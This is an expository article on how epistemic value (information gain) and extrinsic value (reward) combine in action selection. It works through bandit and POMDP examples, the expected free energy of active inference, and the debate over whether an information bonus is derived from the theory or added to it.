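# Epistemic and extrinsic value in action selection: when an agent should be rewarded for learning about its own model

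## The two kinds of value and the choice between them

An agent acting under uncertainty can gain both reward and information from an action, but the most rewarding action is often not the most informative one. For example, a doctor can prescribe the drug with the best record so far or a newer one that little is known about. Today's patient may well do better on the old drug, even though the doctor would learn more from the new one. Decision theory, machine learning and neuroscience all study this conflict as the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Exploitation means taking the option that looks best on present knowledge, while exploration means trying an option in order to learn about it, usually by giving up some reward.

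*Extrinsic value*, which some authors call "pragmatic value", is the expected reward, or preference satisfaction, of an action. *Epistemic value* is the information gain an agent expects from an action, where the agent's objective includes that gain as a separate term. Researchers agree that information is useful, but disagree about whether an agent that already maximises expected reward should get extra reward for learning, particularly for learning the probabilities in its own model of the world.

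### A safe arm and an unknown arm

A small problem with two options shows the conflict. Statisticians call such problems bandits, after the slot machine, and call the options arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Its probability of giving 1 is either 0.8 or 0.2 and stays the same from pull to pull. Before the first pull, the agent considers these two probabilities equally likely. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) simulates a rat in much the same position. One side of its T-shaped maze has a small certain reward, and the other has a larger reward whose probability the rat has to learn.

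The expected reward from one pull of the unknown arm is 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that has one pull left and seeks only reward therefore takes the safe arm. With many pulls left, the choice is less obvious because the unknown arm may turn out to be better.

### What the agent knows and what it wants

A *model* is the set of probabilities that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A *belief* is a probability distribution over something the agent does not know, such as the even split between 0.8 and 0.2. After each observation, the agent revises its belief using Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the possibilities under which the observation was most likely.

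An agent can be uncertain about its present situation or about its model. A *hidden state* is a fact about the present situation that the agent cannot see directly, while a *model parameter* is one of the probabilities in the model. In an example from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, whether a cup of tea has milk in it is a question about a hidden state, and what milky tea tastes like is a question about a parameter. The unknown arm's probability of paying is also a parameter. *State information gain* is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states, taking its model as known. *Parameter information gain* is how much it expects to learn about the model's parameters.

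Active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference, calls state information gain "salience" and parameter information gain "novelty". *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) lists salience, novelty and extrinsic value as the three terms of expected free energy, the quantity that active inference agents minimise when they choose actions.

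The distinction between states and parameters is partly a matter of convention. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual Bayesian treatment of an agent that does not know how its environment behaves. The agent puts a prior over the unknown probabilities and treats them as another hidden variable, so a parameter is in effect a hidden state that never changes. In practice, knowledge of a parameter stays useful for longer, since learning how milky tea tastes helps the agent with every later cup and not just the one in which it has found milk.

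*Reward* is a number that the agent receives after an outcome and tries to accumulate, like the 0.6 from the safe arm. Active inference instead uses a *preference*, a probability distribution over observations that gives the wanted ones a high probability. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) converts rewards into preferences by making the preferred probability of an observation proportional to the exponential of its reward. The logarithm of that probability can then be used in place of the reward.

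A *policy* is a rule that picks actions based on what has happened so far, for example "pull the unknown arm once, and go back to it only if it gave a reward". An agent that commits to a fixed plan, such as "pull the unknown arm twice", cannot use anything it learns along the way. Much of the argument about epistemic value depends on this difference.

The general form of such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components: the states of the world, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards, the possible observations, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to. The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief about it. As long as the agent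 updates that belief correctly, nothing else in its history can improve its choices.

Their example is a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the others look alike. The robot's initial belief gives equal probability to each of the three other cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10% on the first cell, 45% on the second and 45% on the fourth. If it tries to move east again and still sees no goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to about 74%. A policy for a POMDP assigns an action to every such belief.

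### Putting a number on learning

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a new belief *q* is from an old belief *p*. It is the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*) over the possibilities, and it is zero when the beliefs agree and positive otherwise. Going from an even split between two possibilities to certainty about one of them gives a divergence of one bit.

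*Information gain* is the divergence of the belief after an observation from the belief before it, averaged over the observations that the agent thinks it might make. The measure comes from the statistician Lindley, in a 1956 paper in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, give several equivalent ways of writing it. With θ for the unknown, *y* for the observation and H for entropy, they are:

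information gain = expected divergence of the new belief from the old = H(θ) − H(θ | *y*) = H(*y*) − H(*y* | θ)

The vertical bar means "given", so H(θ | *y*) is the agent's average remaining uncertainty about θ after it sees *y*. The expected reduction in uncertainty, H(θ) − H(θ | *y*), is called the mutual information between θ and *y*, and it is never negative. A single odd result can leave an agent less certain than before, but the agent cannot expect an observation to increase its uncertainty.

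Now take one pull of the unknown arm. It pays with an overall probability of 0.5. If it pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability that this is the 0.8 arm from 0.5 to 0.8. If it pays nothing, the probability that this is the 0.2 arm rises to 0.8 in the same way. The agent goes from an even split to an 80/20 split whichever happens, and the divergence is:

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats

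The last of the equivalent forms gives the same answer and helps to explain it. Before the pull, the outcome has an entropy of one bit. Someone who knew the arm's true probability would still face 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether it would pay this time, so the agent can learn only the difference, 0.278 bits, about that probability from the pull.

If the agent knew that an arm gave a reward exactly half the time, that arm would offer the same expected reward of 0.5 but no information gain, because no outcome could change the agent's beliefs about it. Economists call uncertainty about the outcome of a known gamble "risk" and uncertainty about which gamble one faces "ambiguity". The unknown arm involves both risk and ambiguity.

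The agent can learn nothing from the safe arm, so that arm's information gain is zero. Compared with the safe arm, the unknown arm offers 0.1 less expected reward and 0.193 nats more information gain. These figures are in different units, so the agent can't weigh one against the other without an *information weight*, the number of units of reward the objective gives for each nat of information gain. Active inference sets this weight at 1. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows that an agent minimising expected free energy is exactly a reward planner with an information bonus of that weight.

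### History

The mathematical design of experiments grew out of agricultural trials, and by the 1950s statisticians were turning it into a general theory. Lindley wanted to compare experiments whose object was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he later made his measure of the knowledge gained part of a broader Bayesian theory of design, where it is a natural choice for an experimenter whose goal is to learn. In the 1960s, decision analysts studied what a piece of information is worth to someone who has to make a decision. Landmarks of that work include a 1961 work by Raiffa and Schlaifer and Howard's 1966 information value theory. Artificial curiosity dates from about 1990. Schmidhuber (2010) describes a 1990 controller whose intrinsic reward was proportional to the prediction errors of its world model. Such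 a controller keeps returning to whatever is inherently unpredictable. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) tried to fix this by rewarding improvement in the predictions, on top of any external reward. In a partly random test world of 100 states, the model's error fell up to ten times as fast as under random search. *Active inference and epistemic value*, by Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), combined extrinsic and epistemic value as the two parts of (negative) expected free energy.

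### Two views of what information is for

On one view, information matters only through its effect on later reward, and an agent that plans correctly needs no separate term for it. Kaelbling and colleagues draw no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. A robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and one that drives on may crash and so learn that the corridor is a dead end. A correct planner compares policies by their expected reward, taking into account how its beliefs would change as it acts. Information is then worth exactly as much as it improves later choices. Decision analysts call this the *value of information*, the increase in the expected reward an agent can achieve by observing something before deciding.

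The same reasoning covers unknown parameters. The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the policy with the highest expected total reward when the agent takes into account how its beliefs will change. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* calls it an elegant solution to the exploration–exploitation trade-off. When such an agent pulls the unknown arm, it does so because the arm may turn out to be the 0.8 one and there will be time to keep pulling it. On the last pull, the information is worthless to the agent, so it chooses the arm with the highest expected immediate reward.

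Adding an information bonus to a planner that already values information counts that value twice. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), who support such bonuses, point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and that a persistent bonus may steer the agent away from the best policy for the original task.

The correct planner usually can't be computed in practice. Even when the world has only a few states, the possible beliefs about them form a continuum, and the planner has to consider every belief that some sequence of observations could produce.

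That difficulty is one reason for the opposing view that information gain belongs in the objective, since it can substitute for planning that is infeasible. Caron and colleagues define total reward as extrinsic reward plus a scaling factor times an intrinsic reward, which they choose to be information gain about the model's parameters. This gain fades to zero as the agent comes to know its environment, so the distortion fades too. Wei interprets the epistemic term in active inference similarly. The standard objective scores fixed sequences of actions, like an *open-loop planner*, which plans as if it would make no further observations and so assigns no value to gathering information. Wei treats epistemic value as a correction that brings the agent closer to the Bayes-optimal policy.

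The other reason is that knowledge may be a goal in its own right. Lindley's experimenter wants to know the answer even though no later decision depends on it. Friston and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that agents minimise expected free energy in general, which would make epistemic value an inherent part of choosing an action. They also say that this resolves the exploration–exploitation dilemma, because the agent seeks information until there is none left to gain and then chooses actions for their extrinsic value.

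These two reasons need different evidence. By definition, no bonus can raise the expected reward of a Bayes-optimal policy, so anyone who defends the bonus as a substitute for planning has to show that real planners fall short of that policy and that the bonus recovers some of the loss. Anyone who defends it as a goal has to say what the agent should know and show that pursuing information gain gets it there, which it may not. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well the experience it gathers can substitute for the experience that other policies would have gathered. They construct one simple environment in which an agent can maximise an information-gain objective and still do worse by this standard than it could have. The same is true there of objectives based on visit counts, prediction error and the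 agent's degree of control over its surroundings.

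## The information terms in expected free energy

### From free energy to expected free energy

An active inference agent has a *generative model*, P, which assigns a joint probability to hidden states *s*, parameters θ and observations *y*. Exact Bayesian updating usually takes too much computation, so the agent keeps an approximate belief, Q, and adjusts it to minimize *variational free energy*, the average under Q of ln Q(*s*, θ) − ln P(*s*, θ, *y*). This quantity is lowest when Q equals the exact Bayesian posterior, where it equals −ln P(*y*), the "surprise" of the observations.

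That formula deals with observations the agent already has. To choose a policy π, the agent needs a score for observations it has yet to make. Schwartenbeck and colleagues obtain one by making Q depend on the policy and by averaging over possible future observations as well. The result is expected free energy, G:

G(π) = E[ln Q(*s*, θ | π) − ln P(*s*, θ, *y*)]

The agent favours policies with a low G, though theorists dispute whether this second formula really follows from the first. The average E and the terms inside it involve four distributions:

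- Q(*s* | π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state if it follows the policy.
- Q(θ) is its present belief about the parameters, which is the same for every policy.
- P(*y* | *s*, θ) is the probability of an observation given the state and the parameters.
- P(*y*) gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. It stands where a forecast would normally stand, and this is how goals enter the formula.

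The split into extrinsic and epistemic value takes three steps. First, the agent treats its beliefs about states and parameters as independent, so that Q(*s*, θ | π) = Q(*s* | π) Q(θ). Statisticians call this a *mean-field* factorisation. Second, the product rule of probability breaks up the generative model exactly: P(*s*, θ, *y*) = P(θ | *s*, *y*) P(*s* | *y*) P(*y*). The third step is an approximation. In place of P(θ | *s*, *y*) and P(*s* | *y*), it puts Q(θ | *s*, *y*) and Q(*s* | *y*, π), the beliefs that the agent expects to hold after seeing *y*. With the sign reversed, this gives:

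−G(π) ≈ E[ln P(*y*)] + E[ln Q(*s* | *y*, π) − ln Q(*s* | π)] + E[ln Q(θ | *s*, *y*) − ln Q(θ)]

The first term in expected free energy is extrinsic value. The second and third, state information gain and parameter information gain, together make up epistemic value. In the original 2015 version, epistemic value covered only hidden states. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) traces the parameter term to a 2017 paper and expresses it as the mutual information between future observations and parameters.

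*Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the term that the approximation omits, which is the expected divergence between the beliefs the agent would hold after an observation and the beliefs its generative model would assign. The two can differ because P contains preferences where Q contains predictions. The divergence is never negative, so omitting it can make a policy look better than it would under the original formula, but never worse.

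The substitution also matters for exploration. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) finds that a version of the epistemic term that keeps the model's own P(*s* | *y*) can be strongly negative, in which case maximising it does not promote exploration. It can be negative because it equals the true information gain minus the divergence that Da Costa and colleagues identify. The term is a mutual information, which can't fall below zero, only if the agent's own updated belief replaces P(*s* | *y*). *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) therefore writes the split with an approximation sign.

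### Preferences as probabilities

Extrinsic value and information gain can be added only if they have the same unit. Active inference achieves this by expressing preferences as probabilities, whose logarithms are in nats. The safe arm and the unknown arm can between them produce rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, which Wei's exponential conversion turns into preferred probabilities of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. The natural logarithms of these are −1.712, −1.112 and −0.712. They differ by exactly as much as the rewards do, so one unit of reward counts for one nat. (Doubling every reward would double these differences but leave the information gain unchanged, so the choice of scale matters.)

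The safe arm's extrinsic value is −1.112. The unknown arm's is −1.212, the average of −0.712 and −1.712, which preserves the gap of 0.1 in expected reward. The unknown arm's 0.193 nats of information gain more than make up for that gap:

| In nats | Safe arm | Unknown arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extrinsic value | −1.112 | −1.212 |
| Epistemic value | 0 | 0.193 |
| **Expected free energy** | **1.112** | **1.019** |
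| Risk | 1.112 | 0.519 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.500 |

The agent therefore pulls the unknown arm. It would do so even on the last pull, when nothing it learns can earn it more reward, because the information term does not include the number of remaining pulls. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge this feature of their framework and would not expect information to become more valuable to the agent over a longer horizon, although experiments on exploration have found that effect.

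The last two rows of the table show the other common way of dividing expected free energy, into risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the divergence of the observations the agent predicts from those it prefers. *Ambiguity* is the entropy the observation would still have if the agent knew the state and the parameters. The two divisions agree because information gain equals H(*y*) − H(*y* | *s*, θ). Adding H(*y*) to extrinsic value gives negative risk, and H(*y* | *s*, θ) is ambiguity. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves the same equivalence for whole future sequences of states and observations. Some authors measure risk over states instead, which restores the divergence that the approximation dropped.

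Risk and ambiguity mean different things in active inference than in economics. What economists call risk is close to ambiguity in active inference, and parameter information gain reduces what economists call ambiguity. The unknown arm also has lower risk, in the active inference sense, than the safe arm, despite its lower expected reward. The agent is trying to match a spread-out distribution of preferred observations, and the safe arm matches it poorly because it always gives 0.6.

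### What the agent knows of its own model

The chain rule for mutual information splits the information an observation provides about states and parameters together into two parts, the information about the state and the information about the parameters once the state is known. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) makes a similar division for a related objective, using an approximate factorisation. In the two-armed problem, the agent always knows which arm it has pulled, so its state information gain is zero and all 0.193 nats are about a parameter.

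To calculate the parameter term, an agent must represent how well it knows its own probabilities. Discrete active inference models use a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities, specified by one positive number, or count, for each possible outcome. In the running example, an agent that doesn't know the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 might start with a count of 1 for "pays" and 1 for "pays nothing". Each outcome's share of the total is its predicted probability, and the total shows how confident the agent is in that prediction. Counts of 1 and 1 and counts of 100 and 100 both give a payout a predicted probability of 50%. After a single payout, the first prediction rises to 67% and the second to 50.2%.

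The agent keeps a separate list of outcome counts for each hidden state. In the basic learning rule that Da Costa and colleagues give, it adds one to the count of the outcome it has just seen. If it is unsure which state it was in, it divides that one count among the states in proportion to its belief in each.

Suppose the agent imagines seeing an outcome that has a count of *a* out of a total of *n*. Da Costa and colleagues show that its belief about the parameters would move by

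ln *n* − ln *a* + ψ(*a* + 1) − ψ(*n* + 1) ≈ 1/(2*a*) − 1/(2*n*)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The left side is exact and the right side holds for large counts. The parameter term is the average of this quantity over the outcomes the agent predicts. With two possible outcomes, the average of the right side is just 1/(2*n*), so the expected gain halves each time the total count doubles. For two outcomes with equal counts, the formulas give:

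| Count on each outcome | Exact gain (nats) | Large-count approximation (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

By coincidence, counts of 1 and 1 give almost the same gain as the unknown arm. Over many pulls, though, an agent that only has to distinguish 0.8 from 0.2 can learn at most 0.693 nats in total, while an agent with Dirichlet counts always has a little more to learn because it is estimating a continuous quantity.

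The approximation is good once the agent has some experience, but it is poor at the start, when exploration matters most. At a count of 0.25 it gives 1 nat, although an outcome with two possibilities can carry at most 0.693 nats of information. SPM, the software behind many active inference simulations, uses this approximation. Agents that have no counts must estimate the term in other ways. *Scaling active inference* (2019), which applies the theory to reinforcement learning tasks, uses a nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropies.

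### Why the two terms can conflict

State information gain favours observations that clearly identify the hidden state. An agent that has only this term treats its current parameter estimates as exact. If it estimates that an arm gives a reward half the time, it treats the arm as a fair coin, whether that estimate rests on two observations or two thousand. The unknown arm therefore has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats, the entropy of a fair coin. Adding the risk of 0.519 gives an expected free energy of 1.212, so the agent chooses the safe arm, which has a lower value of 1.112. Including the parameter term subtracts 0.193 from the unknown arm's value, which brings it down to 1.019, and the agent chooses that arm instead.

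An agent avoids unpredictable outcomes when it is sure of the odds, but it can be drawn to them when it is unsure, because parameter information gain favours outcomes whose probabilities it knows poorly. These are often the outcomes that look most ambiguous. Schwartenbeck and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated rat that chooses between the safe and the risky arm of a maze in each of 32 trials. The rat's preferences, as log-probabilities, are 4 for the risky arm's large reward, 2 for the safe arm's small reward and −2 for no reward. The risky arm is therefore the better choice only if it gives the large reward more than two-thirds of the time. The rat starts with a count of 0.25 for each outcome of the risky arm, and each observation adds half a count because the learning rate is 0.5.

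When the risky arm gave a reward 50% of the time, the simulated rat sampled it for about ten trials and then settled on the safe arm. When the risky arm gave a reward 75% of the time, the rat kept choosing it. Without the parameter term, a rat that chose almost without randomness never discovered that the 75% arm was better, and one that chose very randomly learned this slowly and developed only a weak preference. Over 1,000 simulated experiments with the 50% arm, the parameter term produced a strong early preference for the risky arm that faded with experience. Random exploration produced no such early preference.

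These simulations show what the parameter term does, but the strength of the early exploration probably depends on how the term is approximated. At the start, the rat expects the risky arm to give a reward half the time, so the arm's average preference is 1, which is 1 nat below the safe arm. An exact information gain could not make up this difference, because it is at most 0.693 nats for two outcomes and only 0.429 nats for counts of 0.25. An agent that calculated the term exactly, with an information weight of 1, would favour the safe arm from the first trial.

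Schwartenbeck and colleagues also compared three agents with preferences. One had only the parameter term, one had only the state term, and the third had neither but chose more randomly. A small reward was one food pellet and a large one was four. In the original task, the parameter-exploring agent quickly learned whether the risky arm was good (85% chance of reward) or bad (15%). The state-exploring agent always took the safe arm, because there was no hidden state to discover and the risky arm looked ambiguous. It therefore earned fewer pellets than it could have when the risky arm was good, but its policy was right when the risky arm was bad.

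The ranking changed in a second task, where the risky arm's odds changed unpredictably between trials and a cue in the maze revealed the current odds. The state-exploring agent checked the cue every time and clearly earned the most. The parameter-exploring agent gained nothing from what it learned on earlier trials, because the odds had changed. When the odds stayed fixed and the cue was available, both agents did about equally well and beat the random one. Parameter information is worth seeking when the world is stable enough for the agent to reuse it.

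### Utility, information or both

Expected free energy reduces to information gain, the objective of Bayesian experimental design, when preferences are removed, and to expected utility when the information terms are removed. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated three agents, one maximising information gain, one maximising expected utility and one minimising the full expected free energy.

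The agents are mice in a T-maze with cheese in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm that shows which. A mouse can move twice and cannot leave the left or right arm after entering it. The preferences are 6 for finding the cheese and −6 for missing it. The cheese is on one side for most of the 50 trials and on the other for a few. The mice know everything about the maze except where the cheese is, and they cannot carry what they learn from one trial to the next, so the experiment concerns only state information.

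Only the mouse that minimised expected free energy consistently scored well, because it always went to the cue and then to the cheese. The mouse that maximised information went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, since it had nothing left to learn and placed no value on the cheese. The mouse that maximised utility was indifferent between visiting the cue and waiting in the centre. If it visited the cue, it then went to the correct arm, and if it didn't, it sometimes guessed.

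This is weaker evidence for an information term than it looks. The utility-maximising mouse used the cue correctly once it had seen it. It did not foresee this when planning because it compared fixed sequences of moves, such as "cue, then left". That sequence ends in the wrong arm half the time, so it looks no better than a guess. A planner that could consider "go to the cue, then to whichever arm it indicates" would visit the cue for the cheese alone. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that standard expected free energy has the same limitation.

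The mouse that minimised expected free energy kept checking the cue even while the cheese stayed in the same arm for 20 trials in a row. A mouse that could learn how often the cheese moves would eventually have stopped checking it.

### How the parameter term can vanish

The mean-field factorisation, the first step in the derivation above, causes a problem for the parameter term, as the unknown arm shows. Before a pull, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a payout and 0.5 to this being the 0.8 arm. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but a factorised belief treats them as independent and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under that belief, a payout gives no information about which arm this is, so the belief about the parameter is the same before and after the imagined outcome, and the information gain is exactly zero.

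Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by calculating the parameter term without the factorised belief. For each imagined state and outcome, they add one count and measure how far the Dirichlet distribution moves. This works for a planner that scores policies one at a time, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Newer planners avoid listing every policy by using *message passing*, in which each part of the model does a local calculation and sends the result to its neighbours. These planners optimise a single objective over the agent's approximate belief, and if that belief is factorised, the parameter term disappears.

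*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) restores the information gain about parameters. It gives each step of the imagined future its own copy of the agent's belief about the parameters, frozen at the current counts. Within a step, the belief after each imagined outcome is the current Dirichlet distribution with one more count, so outcomes and parameters stay linked and the formulas stay simple. The information gain becomes a weight that makes informative outcomes count for more in the planner's calculations. Gains about the observation probabilities enter twice, through ambiguity and through the parameter term.

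Because the counts are frozen, the planner counts the full gain each time a plan visits the same unknown place, although the agent would learn less from the second and third visits than from the first. Replanning after every real step limits this error to the length of one plan.

Waldeck tested the method in two grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to learn what it will observe in each cell of a 5 × 5 maze. The direct route to the goal takes four steps but crosses a cell that may push the agent off course and a patch of fog where it can't tell which cell it is in. An eight-step route along the top avoids both. In the second world, the agent has to learn where its moves lead. A short route ends on ice, from which the agent reaches the goal half the time and otherwise slips into a dead end. A seven-move detour is safe, but the agent starts out knowing nothing about the effects of six of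 those moves.

The comparison planner had the same learning rule but planned only for its preferences. Waldeck also removed terms from the full method one by one. One of these, the "dynamics" term, rewards moves whose result is hard to predict, whether or not the agent can learn anything from them. The results are averages over five runs in the fog maze and three in the detour world:

| Planner | Fog maze: goals in 100 episodes | Detour world: goals in 300 episodes |
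| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 95.8 | 300 |
| Preferences only | 81.4 | 146 |
| Random moves | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Full method without the dynamics term | 94.4 | 298 |
| Full method without parameter gain about moves | 94.4 | 300 |
| Full method without any parameter gain | 0 | 300 |
| Full method without parameter gain or the dynamics term | 0 | 146 |

The parameter term is essential in the fog maze. With the full method, the agent explored the fog first, learned that it was ambiguous, and reached the goal every time from about episode 30. Without the parameter term, the agent still avoided ambiguity, and because every unvisited cell initially looked as ambiguous as possible, it spent all 500 episodes bumping into the wall beside its starting point. The conflict between the two information terms is most extreme here, since an agent with only the ambiguity term did much worse than one with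 neither.

The detour world gives less support to Waldeck's conclusion that the parameter term drives exploration. The dynamics term was enough by itself there, and success fell to the level of the preference-only planner only when both terms were missing. When Waldeck switched learning off, the full method still took the detour in all 300 episodes, because unpredictable moves happened to lie along the safe route, but without the dynamics term it never reached the goal. It kept returning to the first unknown move, because the counts never changed and so the move's expected information gain could not fall. With learning on, a planner that scored every policy separately took the detour in all 100 of its episodes, so the exploration comes from expected free energy itself and not from the message passing.

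The method also did badly in one variant of the detour world. When all four moves were unknown in each of the six cells along the detour, making 24 unknowns instead of six, it reached the goal in only 35 of 200 episodes. The preference-only planner reached it in about 98, and the method without its dynamics term in 159. Waldeck concludes that the approach has an advantage only if the agent can survive its exploration, knowing the model would change its route, and the unknown region is small enough for the information gain to run out.

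## Whether the information term follows from the theory or is added to it

### The argument that an agent must explore

Engineers usually add an information bonus to an agent's reward because it helps the agent explore. Supporters of active inference make the stronger claim that the bonus is already part of what any such agent minimises. They base this on the *free energy principle*, which holds that organisms and other self-organising systems persist by minimising variational free energy, and so keeping their observations unsurprising.

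Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley set out the argument, a *reductio ad absurdum*, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and trace it to the 2015 work of Friston and colleagues. According to the free energy principle, everything in an organism that can change, including whatever sets its policy, changes so as to minimise free energy. An agent that did not expect to choose policies that keep its future free energy low would choose other policies, and so would not be a free energy minimiser. The agent must therefore expect to minimise free energy in the future, and because it has not yet seen the observations, it has to average over them. Supporters take this average to be expected free energy, G. Since a lower G means more information gain, the agent must seek information.

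The argument requires some measure of the free energy that a policy will lead to, but it doesn't establish that G is the right measure.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues propose two tests for such a measure, both taken from variational free energy. Lowering it should bring the agent's updated belief closer to the exact posterior, and it should be an upper bound on the surprise of the observations. They construct a measure that passes both by taking the ordinary formula, making it depend on the policy and averaging over predicted observations. They call it the *free energy of the future*, or FEF. For hidden states alone, the two candidates are:

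FEF(π) = E[ln Q(*s* | *y*) − ln P(*s*, *y*)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(*s* | π) − ln P(*s*, *y*)]

FEF starts from the belief that the agent would hold after the observation, as variational free energy does, while G starts from the belief it holds beforehand. Information gain is the average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs, so subtracting it from FEF gives G:

FEF − information gain = E[ln Q(*s* | *y*) − ln P(*s*, *y*)] − E[ln Q(*s* | *y*) − ln Q(*s* | π)] = G

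On this account, the information term is in G because G is defined to include it. Millidge and colleagues also argue that FEF discourages exploration. If the model P(*s*, *y*) splits into a likelihood P(*y* | *s*) and the predicted state Q(*s* | π), FEF becomes −E[ln P(*y* | *s*)] *plus* information gain. An agent minimising FEF would try to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. Variational free energy contains a similar penalty, which keeps an agent from changing its beliefs too much to fit a single observation.

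Whether FEF really penalises learning depends on how preferences enter the model, as the two-armed problem shows. The previous section combined preferences over outcomes with the agent's own updated belief about the arm. A different model could use the preferred probability of each outcome as the likelihood, whichever kind of arm this is. The results for the unknown arm are:

| In nats | Safe arm | Unknown arm, preferences combined with updated belief | Unknown arm, preferences used as likelihood |
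| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEF | 1.112 | 1.212 | 1.405 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| G | 1.112 | 1.019 | 1.212 |

G is FEF minus information gain under both models. Under the model from the previous section, an agent minimising FEF is indifferent to information and compares only expected rewards. Under the other model, an agent minimising FEF avoids information, and one minimising G is indifferent to it. Millidge and colleagues split P(*s*, *y*) one way for FEF and the other way for G, which makes it look as if one agent avoids information and the other seeks it. Their subtraction supports the weaker conclusion that an agent minimising G always values information by one unit per nat more than an agent minimising FEF does.

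Their point about bounds is more secure. FEF can never be lower than the expected surprise. G is lower whenever information gain exceeds the error in the agent's approximate belief, as it does for the unknown arm, where G is 1.019 and the expected surprise is 1.212. Once G is below the expected surprise, lowering it further can move it away from the quantity it was meant to bound. Millidge and colleagues also examine attempts to derive G directly from expected surprise. One attempt reaches the right expression but averages over states and observations as if they were independent. Turning the result into G requires assuming either that they are independent or that the agent's belief is the same before and after the observation, and under either assumption the agent has nothing to learn.

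### An objective based on predicted and desired futures

Millidge and colleagues offer a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, or FEEF. It is the divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it wants:

FEEF(π) = E[ln Q(*s*, *y* | π) − ln P(*s*, *y*)] = E[ln Q(*y* | *s*) − ln P(*y*)] − information gain

The free energy of the expected future (FEEF) has the same information term as the expected free energy, G. It also reduces to variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so one formula can serve for both perception and planning. "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" suggests that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires FEEF. FEEF equals G minus ambiguity, and the paper describes this difference as a further push to explore, because it draws the agent towards states with uncertain outcomes.

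Uncertain outcomes are not always informative, though. G minus ambiguity is the risk defined in the previous section, which is 1.112 for the safe arm and 0.519 for the unknown arm. An agent minimising FEEF would therefore pull the unknown arm. But an arm known to pay half the time also scores 0.519, although the agent could learn nothing from it. FEEF depends only on the outcomes the agent predicts, because the information term cancels against part of the other term. So an objective can be written with an information term and still give the agent no reason to prefer the more informative of two arms.

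Millidge and colleagues do not object to using G in practice to encourage exploration. They expect that a principled derivation of exploration would have to model several connected time steps and the learning process.

### Four formulas and one definition

Authors write expected free energy in at least four ways, and they often treat these as interchangeable. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, ask whether all four follow from a single definition. They keep the agent's forecast of the future separate from a *target distribution*, which describes the future it wants. The four formulas are:

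- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- minus information gain, minus extrinsic value
- expected energy (the average of −ln of the target probability) minus the entropy of the predicted states

If the definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the formula with information gain is exactly equal to it, and the other two formulas equal each other and are an upper bound on it. All four can be recovered in this sense, but Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for starting from this definition. If the definition is risk over states plus ambiguity, there is a justification, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. Of the other three formulas, however, this definition yields only the energy formula. The formula with information gain is only a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound need not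 minimise the quantity above it. The explicit information term is therefore exact only under the first definition.

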